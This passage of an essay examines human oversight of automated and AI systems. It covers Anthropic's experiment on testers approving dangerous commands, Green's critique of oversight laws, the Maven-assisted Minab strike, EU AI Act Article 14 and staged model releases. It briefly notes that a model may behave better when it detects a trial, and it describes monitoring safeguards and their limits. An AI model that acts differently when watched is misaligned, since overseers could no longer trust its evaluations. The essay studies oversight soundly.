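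Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

An automatic check, in which a trained model examines each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053. The testers caught only six that the automatic check had missed. Using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the automatic check alone.

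Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if the tool can work longer without interruption, so the company had an interest in this result. The testers were also working on an artificial project and had less to lose than a programmer whose own database was at risk. But real users also tire of the requests. Anthropic found that 62 percent of them had switched off permission checks, either entirely or for a certain type of command.

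The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan describes a whole piece of work, which gives the user something to disagree with, while permission requests interrupt the user dozens or hundreds of times a day. The high rejection rate for plans supports Drexler's advice to reserve people's attention for strategic decisions, although it doesn't show that users reject the right plans.

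In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for many users, who now approve a rule about commands instead of each command. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Knight's order program had no similar safeguard. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Governments have relied heavily on the kind of approval that failed in this experiment. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, fourteen emphasize that officials may use their own judgement, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

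Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Freedom to disagree doesn't ensure good judgement. Police in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States have often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant, which kept more people in jail. The seven policies on meaningful involvement do not define it precisely.

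Some of this evidence is open to dispute. A judge who detains more people than an algorithm recommends may be less willing to risk another crime, which is a difference in values and not necessarily an error. Green also cites a case that favours human review, the child-maltreatment hotline where staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes.

But Green's second criticism applies even if reviewers do some good. The promise of human oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, and it lets the agency and the supplier blame a junior official when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing before using it, and to publish the justification for public review and approval. The justification would have to include evidence that the proposed reviewers can do the job. If an agency had run Anthropic's experiment on its own staff, it would have learned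 that they could not do the job.

### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an airstrike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, while the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports over 170, mostly students. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with Maven's help, an average of about one every 86 seconds.

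A military can review a target years before it strikes, and press accounts trace the error about the school to long before the war, so a lack of time to check may not explain it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the site had once been an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that it had changed and recorded this in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

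Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch at the Iranian school that was later hit, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on American press coverage. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that a reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images. The target's entry would have looked as ordinary as the case lists in Peru.

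An extra hour for each target would have helped only if someone had used it to look at newer images or search the other system. Speed may still have contributed. Semafor describes Maven as reducing hours or days of work to minutes, and staff who work that fast may be less likely to look for information the software does not show them.

Accounts conflict over the AI's role. According to American reports relayed by 凤凰网, Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old images and over-reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A spokesperson for Palantir, which supplies Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, some staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not consider its job.

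Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI, for the strike. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site, and quotes the retired general David Petraeus, who believes that a human made the final decision. The Decoder adds that Maven included Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a June interview that it was not clear what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

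The military opened an investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but the Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November 2026, so it is too early to say how much the AI contributed. If Petraeus is right, though, the school was hit even though a human had given the final approval that many oversight rules require.

O'Connor also quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, who says militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

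### Where adoption is slow

War is an extreme case, and many organizations have been slow to let AI make important decisions at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this point in an essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their future, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems use simple, decades-old statistical methods and a few factors chosen by hand. None uses a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models.

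Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason AI deployment is slow. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee every condition it will meet, so testing takes longer. They contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games within hours by playing against itself. The cars improved in a similar way, collecting better data as they drove in more realistic conditions, but this took over two decades because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed.

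They expect slow adoption to remain the norm where mistakes are costly, and they want regulators to step in where it doesn't. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices in which automated trading may have played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers. These pause trading when prices move too far, which gives people time to think without requiring them to approve each trade.

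If they are right, people will often have more time for review than critics of review fear. But their list covers decisions about individuals, mostly in settings such as courts, insurance and welfare, and leaves out war and software development, where Maven and coding agents spread quickly even though mistakes can be serious.

Slow adoption also helps only if people use the time to run the right tests. One of the essay's own examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, made by the hospital software company Epic. It seemed accurate in Epic's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This made the tool look good on old records, which already contained the prescription, but didn't help it detect sepsis in patients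 nobody had diagnosed yet.

### The European duty of oversight

The European Union's AI Act will make human oversight compulsory for systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

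The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed it, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems listed in the Act's third annex and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

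Article 14 takes account of some of the research on reviewers by naming automation bias and requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that awareness won't be enough, since instructions do not prevent the bias. A stop button has limits too. Knight's staff kept their system connected to the market while they looked for the fault, and they lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

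The article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. National or EU lawmakers can waive this for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. If two reviewers each caught 13.6 percent of errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 25 percent. Two reviewers who see the same screen and share the same bias would probably catch fewer.

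Article 14 can still work despite these weaknesses, because it does not require a person to approve every output. Oversight must suit the system's risks and level of autonomy, and providers can build part of it into the product. A company could combine automatic limits, careful review of a sample of outputs, and a person with authority to stop the system. Whether that counts as effective will depend heavily on the missing standards and on whether regulators ask for evidence that reviewers catch errors.

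### What a short trial can reveal

AI companies can also gain time by releasing a model in stages. Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models, so in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, to let them secure their software. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

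The restricted release was only partly a pilot run, because it mainly gave defenders a head start. It also let Anthropic learn from real use, but organizations chosen to secure software were unlikely to show how criminals would use the model. Zalando's cautious first experiment had a similar problem, because its overrides were not typical. Restricting access also excludes outsiders like those who exposed Sakana's false speedups. Epoch AI's June review of Mythos's hacking ability relied on public evidence.

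Amodei announced another kind of delay in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research (work on making AI more capable). This gives staff time to find faults before the model helps to build its successors.

Two weeks of testing can be enough to find fairly rare faults, because a company can run many copies of a model at once. Suppose testers give it 10,000 varied tasks a day, or 140,000 in all. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks then has about a 75 percent chance of appearing, and one that occurs once in a million has about a 13 percent chance. Someone still has to notice the fault when it appears. At two minutes a task, checking everything would occupy 42 people for all 14 days, so the company would probably rely on AI critics to choose what people read.

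Adding tasks to a trial does not help if the trial lacks the conditions that cause the fault. Knight had introduced its new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but the fault did not appear, presumably because no order used the recycled setting until the stock exchange's program opened on 1 August. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved bizarrely in long conversations, and Narayanan and Kapoor infer that its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. A trained model may also behave better when it can tell that it is in a trial, as peralice's tentative results for Fable 5.2 suggest.

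The Epic tool's main fault was that it missed two cases out of three. A small hospital trial could easily have found this, but only by following the patients the tool did not flag. Doctors who checked only its warnings would have found the false alarms but none of the missed cases.

Some harms take too long to appear in a short trial. Green cites research showing that people's skills can deteriorate when a machine takes over part of their work. A two-week trial of a coding agent won't show whether programmers can still find a serious bug after relying on it for two years. To learn that, a company would have to test them again later, preferably alongside programmers who had used the agent less.

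Other faults appear only at full scale. A broker can test an order program with a few small trades without moving the market. On 1 August 2012, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume in 37 stocks, whose prices moved by more than 10 percent.
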